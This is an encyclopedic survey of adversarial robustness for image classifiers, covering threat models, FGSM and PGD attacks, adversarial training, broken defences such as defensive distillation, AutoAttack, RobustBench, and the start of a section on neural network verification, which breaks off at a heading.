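# Adversarially robust machine learning: faster robust training, verification, generalisation bounds and worst-case evaluation

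## What adversarial robustness is, and the agenda set out in December 2018

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs within predefined limits. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are usually deep neural networks that take in pixel values and return a label. A classifier can be very accurate on new photographs and still mislabel one that has been altered too slightly for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were the first to report this for deep networks. They searched for small changes to an image that would maximise the network's error, and found that a barely perceptible change was enough to make it mislabel the image. The same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on different data.

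An input altered in this way is an adversarial example. The usual illustration is a photograph of a pig, which a network labels "pig" with 91% confidence and then, with a faint pattern added, "airliner" with 99%. The pattern looks like static, but random static rarely changes the label. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that adversarial examples are rare in random directions and common in directions that an attacker has calculated.

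In December 2018, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University and Aleksander Mądry of MIT gave a tutorial on adversarial robustness at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Packt Hub (2018), a technology news site, reported that Mądry opened with the risks of deploying machine learning and that Kolter followed with worked examples of attacks and methods of proof. Mądry and Kolter's slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, end with a short list of what the field still lacked. Readers need the definitions and the few algorithms that the two speakers treated as settled to understand that list.

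### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, may change and wants. In his 2017 talk *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, Mądry made specifying a threat model his first principle and added that one should also say which vulnerabilities are acceptable. A white-box attacker has the network's weights, while a black-box attacker can only send queries, or must build the attack on another network and hope that it transfers.

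The permitted changes form the perturbation set, written Δ. Each perturbation δ has one entry per pixel value, and researchers usually define Δ by limiting a norm of δ, which measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry, the ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries. The most common choice of Δ is the ℓ∞ ball, all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. For colour images, a typical ε is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.031 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

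This ball is a convenient but not very good approximation of "all images a person would regard as the same picture". If ε reaches half the brightness range, the attacker can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier could be robust. A small ball, however, leaves out some changes that a person would ignore. Mądry and Kolter pointed out that a rotation plus a shift is enough to fool the best vision models, although such a change typically alters many pixels by far more than a small ε. On their slide about which perturbations to allow, they call this an important question "(that we put aside)".

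### Standard risk and robust risk

Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on an input x whose correct label is y. The loss is a number that grows as the model gives less weight to the right answer. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the standard risk small, that is, the average loss over the data distribution:

E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Nothing in this expression concerns an adversary. Adversarial examples can be so rare among all the images near x that they leave the average untouched, which is why a model can have excellent test accuracy and no robustness whatever. Robust risk replaces each input by its worst version in the perturbation set before taking the average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took the minimisation of this quantity as their central problem:

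min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the defender solves the outer minimisation. Because the maximum is inside, the attacker moves second, knows θ in full and can tailor the perturbation to the finished model. If the defender drives the robust risk close to zero, no perturbation in Δ will fool the model, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Min-max problems like this have a long history in robust optimisation, which the 2017 paper traces back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

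### The linear case, where the answer is exact

For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem with a formula. For a linear classifier it takes a few lines. Let the classifier compute w·x + b and answer +1 or −1 according to the sign. With the correct label y written as +1 or −1, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive exactly when the answer is right. A perturbation δ adds y(w·δ) to the margin, which is a sum of separate terms y·wᵢ·δᵢ, one per coordinate. The attacker can therefore treat each coordinate on its own. The most damaging choice within [−ε, ε] is δᵢ = −y·ε·sign(wᵢ), and it costs the margin ε|wᵢ|. Adding up the coordinates gives

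worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

If w = (1, −2, 0.5), then ‖w‖₁ = 3.5, and an attacker with ε = 0.1 can reduce an input's margin by up to 0.35. For a correctly classified input with y = +1 and margin 0.3, the perturbation (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) reduces the margin to −0.05, so the classifier gives the wrong answer. At ε = 0.08, the attacker could reduce the margin by only 0.28, so the formula would prove the input safe.

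Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if w has n entries of average magnitude m, the attacker can shift the output by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays at ε. They trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale digits. Its error rate was 1.6% on the ordinary images and 99% on images perturbed with ε = 0.25.

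Robust training is also exact here, because one can minimise the usual loss with the worst-case margin in place of the ordinary margin. (The formula printed in the 2014 paper puts the label outside the bracket, which is right only for y = +1.) The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles ordinary ℓ1 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, but it acts inside the loss, so its effect fades once the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin. Zhang (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, worked through the tutorial's version of this exercise on images of the digits 0 and 1. The ordinary classifier got two unperturbed test images wrong and the robust one got nine, a small example of the drop in accuracy discussed below.

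Goodfellow and his co-authors went further and proposed that deep networks have adversarial examples because they too behave almost linearly. This is less certain, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one, the opposite of what the proposal implies. Researchers are still studying the cause, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests. The linear case remains a sound guide to the arithmetic, and it led directly to the first attack that needed little computation.

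### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, treats the loss as if it were linear around x and then does what one would do to a linear model. The attacker runs the network forward on x to get the loss, runs it backward to get the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, keeps only the sign of each entry, and takes one step of size ε:

x + ε·sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

For logistic regression this is the true worst case. For a deep network it is an estimate based on the gradient at a single point, but it is often good enough. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error rate of a network they had trained on MNIST to 89.4% at ε = 0.25.

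Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and looks at the slope again after each. It starts from x or from a random point in the ball around it, and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip( xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)), x − ε, x + ε )

where α is the step size. The clipping is the projection: any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the boundary. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The pixel moves to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and there it stays. If the gradient turns round after the second step, because the other pixels have moved too, the pixel goes back down, a correction that FGSM has no chance to make.

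### Training on the worst perturbation

To train a robust model by gradient descent one needs the gradient, with respect to θ, of an expression that contains a maximum. The rule the field uses is to find the worst perturbation δ*, hold it fixed, and take the ordinary gradient of the loss at x + δ*. The justification is Danskin's theorem. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of g(θ, δ) over a compact set of δ, and suppose that g is differentiable in θ with a gradient that is continuous in θ and δ together. If the maximiser δ* is unique, then

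∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

Changing θ also shifts δ*, but to first order this shift adds no extra term, because δ* is already the best the attacker can do.

Neural networks break the conditions in several ways. Their usual building block, the ReLU, which outputs max(z, 0), has a kink at zero. PGD finds local maxima, which may not be global. Ties are also a problem. When two perturbations are equally bad, a step that lowers the loss at one can raise it at the other, so a maximiser does not always yield a downhill direction, contrary to a corollary in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. (For g = θδ with δ equal to 1 or −1, φ is |θ|, which increases in every direction from θ = 0.) The case for the rule is therefore mostly empirical. The training loss goes down, and *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of the tutorial's accompanying notes, reports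 that the procedure works better the more nearly the attack solves the inner problem.

Adversarial training takes more computing time than ordinary training. An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. With a k-step PGD attack, each training step needs k such pairs to build the perturbation and one more to update the parameters. Training therefore takes about eight times as long with seven attack steps, and about forty-one times as long with forty.

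### The state of belief in 2018

Those two settings are the ones in Mądry and colleagues' 2017 experiments, which most people in 2018 regarded as the reference result. On MNIST they trained with 40 steps at ε = 0.3, and the network classified 98.8% of ordinary test images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained with 7 steps at ε = 8. Their larger CIFAR-10 network, after each of three kinds of training, gave these accuracies:

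| Training | Unperturbed | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

In the middle row, training on a weak attack produced a network that performed better on attacked images than on clean ones but had no robustness to a stronger attack.

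The case for trusting PGD, rather than expecting another attack to supersede it as it had superseded FGSM, rested on the shape of the loss. Mądry and his co-authors restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, yet their loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, so that robustness to PGD would mean robustness to all such "first-order" attacks. The experiment gave the conjecture decent support, but Mądry pointed out that it used only first-order methods, so there could be much worse perturbations that these methods would not find.

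The paper's other lasting finding was that robust classification needs more capacity, roughly the size of the network, than ordinary classification. A boundary that keeps a whole box around each point on the correct side has to be more intricate than one that separates only the points themselves. When the team trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same digit for every input, though they learned the ordinary task well enough. On CIFAR-10 the wider network raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%, and accuracy on clean images from 79.4% to 87.3%. The team concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach" and invited others to break their models. The MNIST results gave some support for that optimism, but the CIFAR-10 classifier failed on more than half of its attacked inputs, and the team called its robustness "still far from satisfactory".

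### What an attack can show and what a proof can show

Every robust accuracy in that table comes from a search for adversarial examples. If PGD finds none for an image, one may still exist. The share of images classified correctly under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and stronger attacks can only lower that share. The MNIST network's accuracy falls from 95.6% under FGSM to 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% under 100 steps, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts.

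A proof errs the other way. Most methods compute a region that certainly contains everything the network could output for inputs in the perturbation set, and then check that the right label wins throughout. The region is usually too big, so the method fails to certify some images that are in fact safe. The share it does certify, the certified accuracy, is a lower bound. The truth lies between:

certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

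Code in the tutorial's notes trains an MNIST network to minimise a provable bound at ε = 0.1. A 40-step PGD attack then produces 7.79% error, and no allowed attack can produce more than 9.67%, so the network's true worst-case accuracy is between 90.33% and 92.21%. For a similar network trained on PGD examples, the attack finds only 2.86% error, but the same proof technique gives no useful guarantee, so worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 97.14%. The bound for that network became informative only when the code shrank ε a thousandfold.

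An exact verifier can in principle close the gap. Given enough time, it either proves an image safe or finds a perturbation that makes the network misclassify it, but the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

### The closing slide

Mądry and Kolter grouped their requests under algorithms, theory and data, then added a "major need". The algorithms requests were faster robust training and verification, smaller models and, with a question mark, new architectures. The theory requests were better bounds on robust generalisation (how far robustness on the training data carries over to new data) and new regularisation techniques. The data requests were new datasets and a more comprehensive set of perturbations. The major need was "more of a worst-case mindset", by which they meant adaptive evaluation and verification at larger scale.

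The algorithmic requests were based mostly on the difficulties already described. An earlier slide, headed "Adversarial Robustness is Not Free", states that optimisation becomes harder and models need to be larger. Robust training also takes k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. The only argument for studying architectures was that nobody had yet done so. The notes say that every design in use had been developed for ordinary training and was probably not the best for robust training.

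The only work the slide cites for verification is *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018), which showed that a network can be trained to be easy to verify. With an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1, an exact verifier proved 19% of a sample of 100 images safe, with an hour allowed for each. After training had pushed many weights to zero and the small ones that remained had been removed, the verifier proved 89.13% of test images safe with a limit of two minutes. Adding a penalty that encourages each ReLU to stay on or stay off across the whole perturbation set made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

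The speakers supported the requests for theory with plots of accuracy during training. The gap between training and test accuracy was small for an ordinary network and large for a robust one, and the speakers noted that regularisation did not seem to help. As a partial explanation, they cited a theorem by Schmidt and colleagues showing that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning.

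A second theorem, by Tsipras and colleagues, concerns the gap in accuracy on clean images between ordinary and robust networks. Suppose one feature predicts the label well but imperfectly, while many others each predict it only slightly. Ordinary training combines the weak features into a very accurate predictor. An attacker can flip all of them with tiny changes, so a robust model has to ignore them and accept the lower accuracy of the single strong feature. Both theorems concern artificial distributions, so they show that such gaps can exist but don't establish that these effects explain the plots for photographs.

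The request for data had the least evidence behind it, though it is hard to disagree with. Rotations and shifts fool models, but the commonly used small norm balls exclude them. MNIST also made the methods look better than they were. In the tutorial's experiment, adversarial training lowered the error on clean digits from 1.06% to 0.85%, but the notes warn that this is an artefact of MNIST and that readers should not expect it elsewhere.

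By December 2018, researchers had broken a long series of published defences, often quickly, which showed why worst-case evaluation needs adaptive attacks. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* points out that there are often thousands of ways to make any fixed attack fail without making the model safer, so resisting a fixed attack is not enough to show that a defence works.

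Verification at scale would make robustness estimates independent of the attacker's ingenuity, and NeurIPS's abstract for the tutorial promised to emphasise it. But the methods still had a long way to go, especially for larger images. According to the notes, the best model on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 had about 55% error under attack, while the lowest error that could be guaranteed was above 70%. Xiao and colleagues' exact verifier could prove 20.27% of test images safe at that ε.

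## Broken defences and the case for worst-case evaluation, 2013–2021

The discovery of adversarial examples in 2013 set off a search for defences, and one of the first failed in a way that later became common. In 2014 Gu and Rigazio put an autoencoder, a network meant to clean its input, in front of an MNIST classifier. The pair withstood attackers who did not know about the autoencoder, but an attacker who did could treat the two networks as one. The combination was then more vulnerable than the classifier alone, as Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues recount in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018).

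### Defensive distillation and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Defensive distillation looked far stronger. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The method alters the softmax, the final step of a classifier, which converts the network's raw class scores (its logits, written z) into probabilities. A temperature T controls how sharply the probabilities favour the highest score:

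softmax(z, T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The defender trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second network with the same architecture and temperature, using the first network's output probabilities as labels for the training images. The defender deploys the second network at temperature 1. Papernot's team reasoned that probabilities carry more information than bare labels and would make the network more robust to perturbed images. The success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%.

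The improvement was an unintended effect of the arithmetic. The second network is trained with its logits divided by T before the softmax. In use the temperature is 1, so the logits enter the softmax T times larger than in training. For example, if T is 30 and there are only two classes, a gap of 5 between the divided logits gives the wrong class a probability of 0.7% during training. In use the gap is 150 and that probability is about 10⁻⁶⁵, which rounds to zero in the usual 32-bit precision.

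An attack such as FGSM follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class y. That gradient is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summing over the wrong classes i

When p_y rounds to 1 and the other probabilities round to 0, the gradient is exactly zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. But multiplying all the logits by 30 does not change which is largest, so the network labels every image, including adversarial examples, as it would at temperature 30 and makes the same errors.

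In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the softmax inputs again and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack made a distilled MNIST network assign a chosen wrong class to 96.4% of images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack. It avoids the softmax and uses the margin between the highest wrong logit and the correct one, which is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image. The attacker maximises this margin minus λ times the size of the perturbation, and adjusts λ by binary search to find the smallest change that succeeds. The attack succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

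### Obfuscated gradients at ICLR 2018

By 2018 iterative attacks like these had become the standard test, and new defences seemed to pass it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design deprived the attacker of a usable gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of these defences completely and one partly, each within the threat model its designers had chosen. The other two defences were PGD training, from Mądry's team, and a close relative of it. The attacks could not bring their accuracy below the figures their designers had reported.

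One of three gradient problems was the shattered gradient, which is missing or incorrect because some operation in the model is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues used the true encoding on the forward pass and a smooth approximation on the backward pass, which they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The approximation makes each step slightly inaccurate, but the errors matter little over many steps.

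A model that behaves randomly produces stochastic gradients. One defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, so a single gradient reflected only one random choice of size and padding. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many such choices as "computationally impossible". The attackers averaged the gradient over a sample of these choices at each step of the attack, a method known as Expectation over Transformation.

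Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long computation before it classifies. PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network that has learnt which images are likely, to move each input towards a more likely image nearby. A gradient passed back through these steps shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large. BPDA also worked against PixelDefend, by skipping the long computation when passing the gradient back.

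The results below are for four of the defences, without adversarial training added. Two used CIFAR-10 and two used ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Accuracy the designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations such as image quilting (ImageNet) | Shattered and stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
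| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

The gradient at an input describes how the loss changes very close to that input. An adversarial example is a different input, some distance away, that the model gets wrong. A defence can therefore flatten, randomise or corrupt the gradient at the original input without changing the model's wrong answer on the adversarial example.

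This explains the symptoms that Athalye and colleagues recommend looking for. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so black-box attacks should never do better. Attacks with many steps should beat single-step attacks, a larger ε should help the attacker, and with no limit on ε the attack should always succeed. If any of these conditions fails, the attack is malfunctioning. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training violated the first condition, with 80% accuracy under the designers' white-box attack but 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 30%, below the 47% that PGD training kept without the encoding. The designers had trained their network against a weak attack, and it had learnt to resist only that attack.

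### The argument for worst-case evaluation

These failures gave weight to an argument that can be set out in four lines:

1. The attacker chooses the input, and does so after the defender has fixed the model.
2. Average error says little about inputs that are rare in the data.
3. If a particular attack finds no errors, that is only weak evidence that there are none.
4. So a claim of robustness needs either a proof or a determined attack designed against the finished defence.

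Adversarial examples are easier to defend against when the attacker has to move first. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) observed that such an attacker, using a procedure that ignored the defender's model, would produce a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender could collect samples and train on them. Detectors of adversarial examples often succeeded only in this easier setting. Uesato and colleagues reproduced one that flagged any image to which a generative model gave a low likelihood. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary images, it caught 99.7% of PGD's adversarial examples. When they changed the attack to seek a high likelihood as well as a wrong label, the detector caught none.

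For the second premise, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails, though someone who deliberately searches for the failure might find it.

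Uesato and colleagues made the third premise precise. Write L(θ) for the true robust risk and L̂(θ, f) for the average loss under one particular attack f. They named the difference obscurity:

obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

Nobody can compute L(θ) for a large network, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on the obscurity. One such attack, SPSA, needs no gradient. It shifts all the pixels up or down at random by a finite amount, compares the loss with that of the opposite shift, and averages many such comparisons to choose a direction. SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75%, under the strongest of the original attacks, to below 10%. Ordinary PGD broke a denoising network that had won a NeurIPS defence competition against over 100 black-box attackers. The network's accuracy on ImageNet was 75% when the attack ignored the denoiser, but fell to 0% when the attack used the denoiser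 and classifier together.

The same test supported adversarial training. A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 47% of images correctly under a gradient-based attack and 51% under SPSA, and only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not SPSA. This is decent evidence that PGD misses few adversarial examples on such networks, though Uesato's team called it far from conclusive.

Carlini and colleagues gave two reasons for worst-case testing that apply even when there is no attacker. First, if a determined adversary cannot make a system fail, unforeseen randomness in the real world probably will not either. Second, robustness measures something that accuracy misses. Classifiers are as accurate as people on many sets of ordinary images, but small perturbations can reduce their accuracy to chance, which suggests that they reach their answers in a very different way. The team still required a threat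 model for these purposes, because without one no experiment could refute a claim of robustness.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made another version of the argument in a 2018 essay on optimising worst-case performance. Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend, and he was concerned with the system's own failures. A powerful system that fails catastrophically could quickly do irreversible damage, so a good average on the training distribution is not enough. Developers need to know that the system will never fail too badly, even in new conditions or with small probability. This requirement tolerates ordinary mistakes, which robust classification does not, but it covers a far wider range of inputs than a small ball around each test image. Robust risk is only a step towards such a guarantee, because it is still an average over images. Uesato and colleagues,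 who thank Christiano for early discussions, therefore treated robust risk as a proxy for the worst case over all inputs.

### Are small-norm attackers realistic?

The usual threat model assumes an attacker who takes a randomly drawn photograph and changes it by an amount too small to notice. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty defence papers and looked for a real system whose attackers would have to obey them. They could not find a compelling example.

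Real attackers have more freedom than those limited to small changes to an existing image. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or refilm it from a television, because viewers will tolerate visible changes. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, with no original to stay close to. Putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down is much easier than subtly altering it to fool a self-driving car, which was the most common example in the literature. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs in any case.

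An attacker can also submit ordinary images until the model misclassifies one, which Gilmer's team called the test set attack. Many defences, including PGD training, make this easier because they raise the error rate on unperturbed images. The team also tested Mądry's MNIST network, which nobody had broken within the ℓ∞ ball it was trained to resist. An attack that changed only background pixels, by any amount, reduced its accuracy to 0% while leaving each digit legible. Drawing a straight line across the digit at a random angle caused an error after a median of six attempts.

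Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with his colleagues about the test set attack and wrote a subsection to say so. He argued that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, even if they are few. FGSM produces only one point for each image, a tiny part of the input space, but most undefended networks are very likely to misclassify it. He proposed choosing between models based on how often one expects to face an attacker. In an example from his earlier work, one robust model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs.

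Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, conceded that norm balls are "highly limited" but argued that a model without robustness to small perturbations will almost certainly lack it under more realistic threats. This holds if the realistic attacker could also make the small changes, which is true of someone who uploads a file and can set every pixel, but not of someone using spray paint. Another reply is that such robustness has uses outside security. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists transfer learning, interpretability and generalisation among them.

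These replies justify the norm ball as a research problem, which Gilmer and colleagues did not dispute. Their objection still holds against the many papers that presented small perturbations as a pressing danger to deployed systems. It does not weaken the case for worst-case evaluation, which applies to any perturbation set. Gilmer and colleagues suggested scoring models on families of transformations held out from training, because finding the worst perturbation in a norm ball is NP-hard in general and published scores kept collapsing. Scores on held-out transformations are easier to trust as measurements, but they are averages, so they are a poor guide to how a model would fare against an attacker who chooses the transformation after studying it. The team itself doubted that they would be a cure-all against an intelligent adversary.

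### Thirteen more defences

Researchers followed the advice about adaptive attacks, and the share of new defences tested against them rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these defences were now robust. They chose thirteen from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences to represent different ideas, and circumvented every one. Most gave no more protection than an undefended baseline. They sent their results to the designers, and all but one group, which never replied, agreed that the attacks worked.

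By then, designers had the tools to find these failures themselves. Every successful attack used known techniques and was simpler than the adaptive attack in the paper that proposed the defence. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without asking what would break their own.

One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, masked gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which activations are kept and make the loss jump, so the gradient describes the loss only up to the next jump. With adversarial training added, its designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

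Another defence detected adversarial examples by adding random noise to the input and checking whether the logits shifted more than they would for an ordinary image. It could detect PGD because PGD drives the network to abnormal confidence in the wrong class. It could detect the Carlini-Wagner attack because that attack stops just past the boundary between two classes, where noise easily changes the answer back. The designers claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr's team instead searched for a perturbed image whose logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. Detection fell to 17%, and then to zero when they also averaged over the noise. The designers had tried averaging too, but it achieved little because they kept PGD's usual objective.

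A third defence ended with log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but makes the gradients unstable on a computer. Removing this operation broke the defence. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### AutoAttack and the rules of RobustBench

A month later, Croce and Hein (2020) tried to automate evaluation as much as possible. Their paper, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, presented AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

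Two of them are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. The step starts at 2ε, so the search first ranges across the whole ball. At set checkpoints the program looks back, and if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best value has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. One version uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

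DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Dividing by a gap between logits removes the effect of scale. If the logits are 5, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25. Multiplying every logit by 30, as defensive distillation in effect does, leaves the loss unchanged. On one CIFAR-10 network, the attack using cross-entropy left an apparent accuracy of 79.67%, while the attack using the new loss reduced it to 41.16%. AutoAttack includes a targeted form of the attack with the new loss, which uses a slightly different denominator and targets the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.

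The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label by repeatedly treating the boundary between two classes as flat and moving towards it. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. It tries up to 5,000 random changes to the image and keeps those that help.

Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 deterministic models from published papers. It found lower accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. For the exception, it came within 0.03 points of an attack that needs far more computation. The accuracy of the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's team fell by only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. No component was reliable by itself. On the model where each did worst, the cross-entropy version fell short of the best attack by 89 points,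 Square Attack by 70, FAB by 59 and the DLR version by just under 12.

AutoAttack became the standard test of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020. A model must satisfy three conditions to enter:

- Its gradients with respect to the input must not be zero in general.
- It must give the same output each time it receives the same input.
- It must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies.

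These conditions correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. Designers must also describe their method in a public paper and share the trained model so that the maintainers can run the test. An entry without a shared model may appear temporarily as "unverified". The main leaderboards fix ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet in the ℓ∞ norm.

### A fixed test or a tailored one

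RobustBench's maintainers accept that adaptive evaluation cannot be standardised. They claim only that a fixed test is accurate in most cases for the models they admit. This is compatible with what Tramèr and colleagues found, because the admission rules exclude many designs on which fixed attacks do badly. The leaderboard therefore omits randomised defences and those that optimise at test time, some of which may be useful. The maintainers acknowledge this bias and promise to relax the rules if reliable standard tests appear.

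Despite its limits, AutoAttack's fixed test has advantages over tailored attacks. Tailored attacks take expert time, and their strength depends on who designs them. The thirteen cases showed that designers who have spent months on a defence are poorly placed to break it. AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model and needs no tuning. On the adversarially trained networks at the top of the 2021 leaderboard, adding a further attack lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points. This agreement does not prove that a stronger attack would fail, but it is consistent with the earlier evidence that gradient methods miss few of these networks' weaknesses.

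AutoAttack can expose an inflated claim about a defence with a new mechanism and still greatly overestimate the defence's robustness. One network on the leaderboard used k-winners-take-all, which satisfies all three conditions. Its designers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. The maintainers then ran Square Attack with 30 restarts, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a different network with the same mechanism, using an attack tailored to it.

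This case led the maintainers to add a warning, which appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. The warning automates an old check for whether a black-box attack beats white-box ones. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) went further by using a program to assemble the ensemble, but it drew on the same stock of attacks. A designer could still find, deliberately or accidentally, a mechanism that defeats them all. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and RobustBench invites outsiders to attack its entries and publishes any lower accuracy they find next to AutoAttack's figure.

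## The first neural network verifiers, 2017–2018

Verification replaces the search for a stronger attack with a proof. A verifier takes a trained network f, a set X of inputs and a property of the output. It tries to prove that every input in X satisfies the property, or to find one that violates it. For robustness, X is the set of allowed versions of one image, and the property is that the correct class y keeps the highest logit:

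f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every x′ in X and every wrong class j

X contains far too many points to test one by one, so the verifier has to reason about the whole region at once.

### Why ReLUs turn a proof into a search

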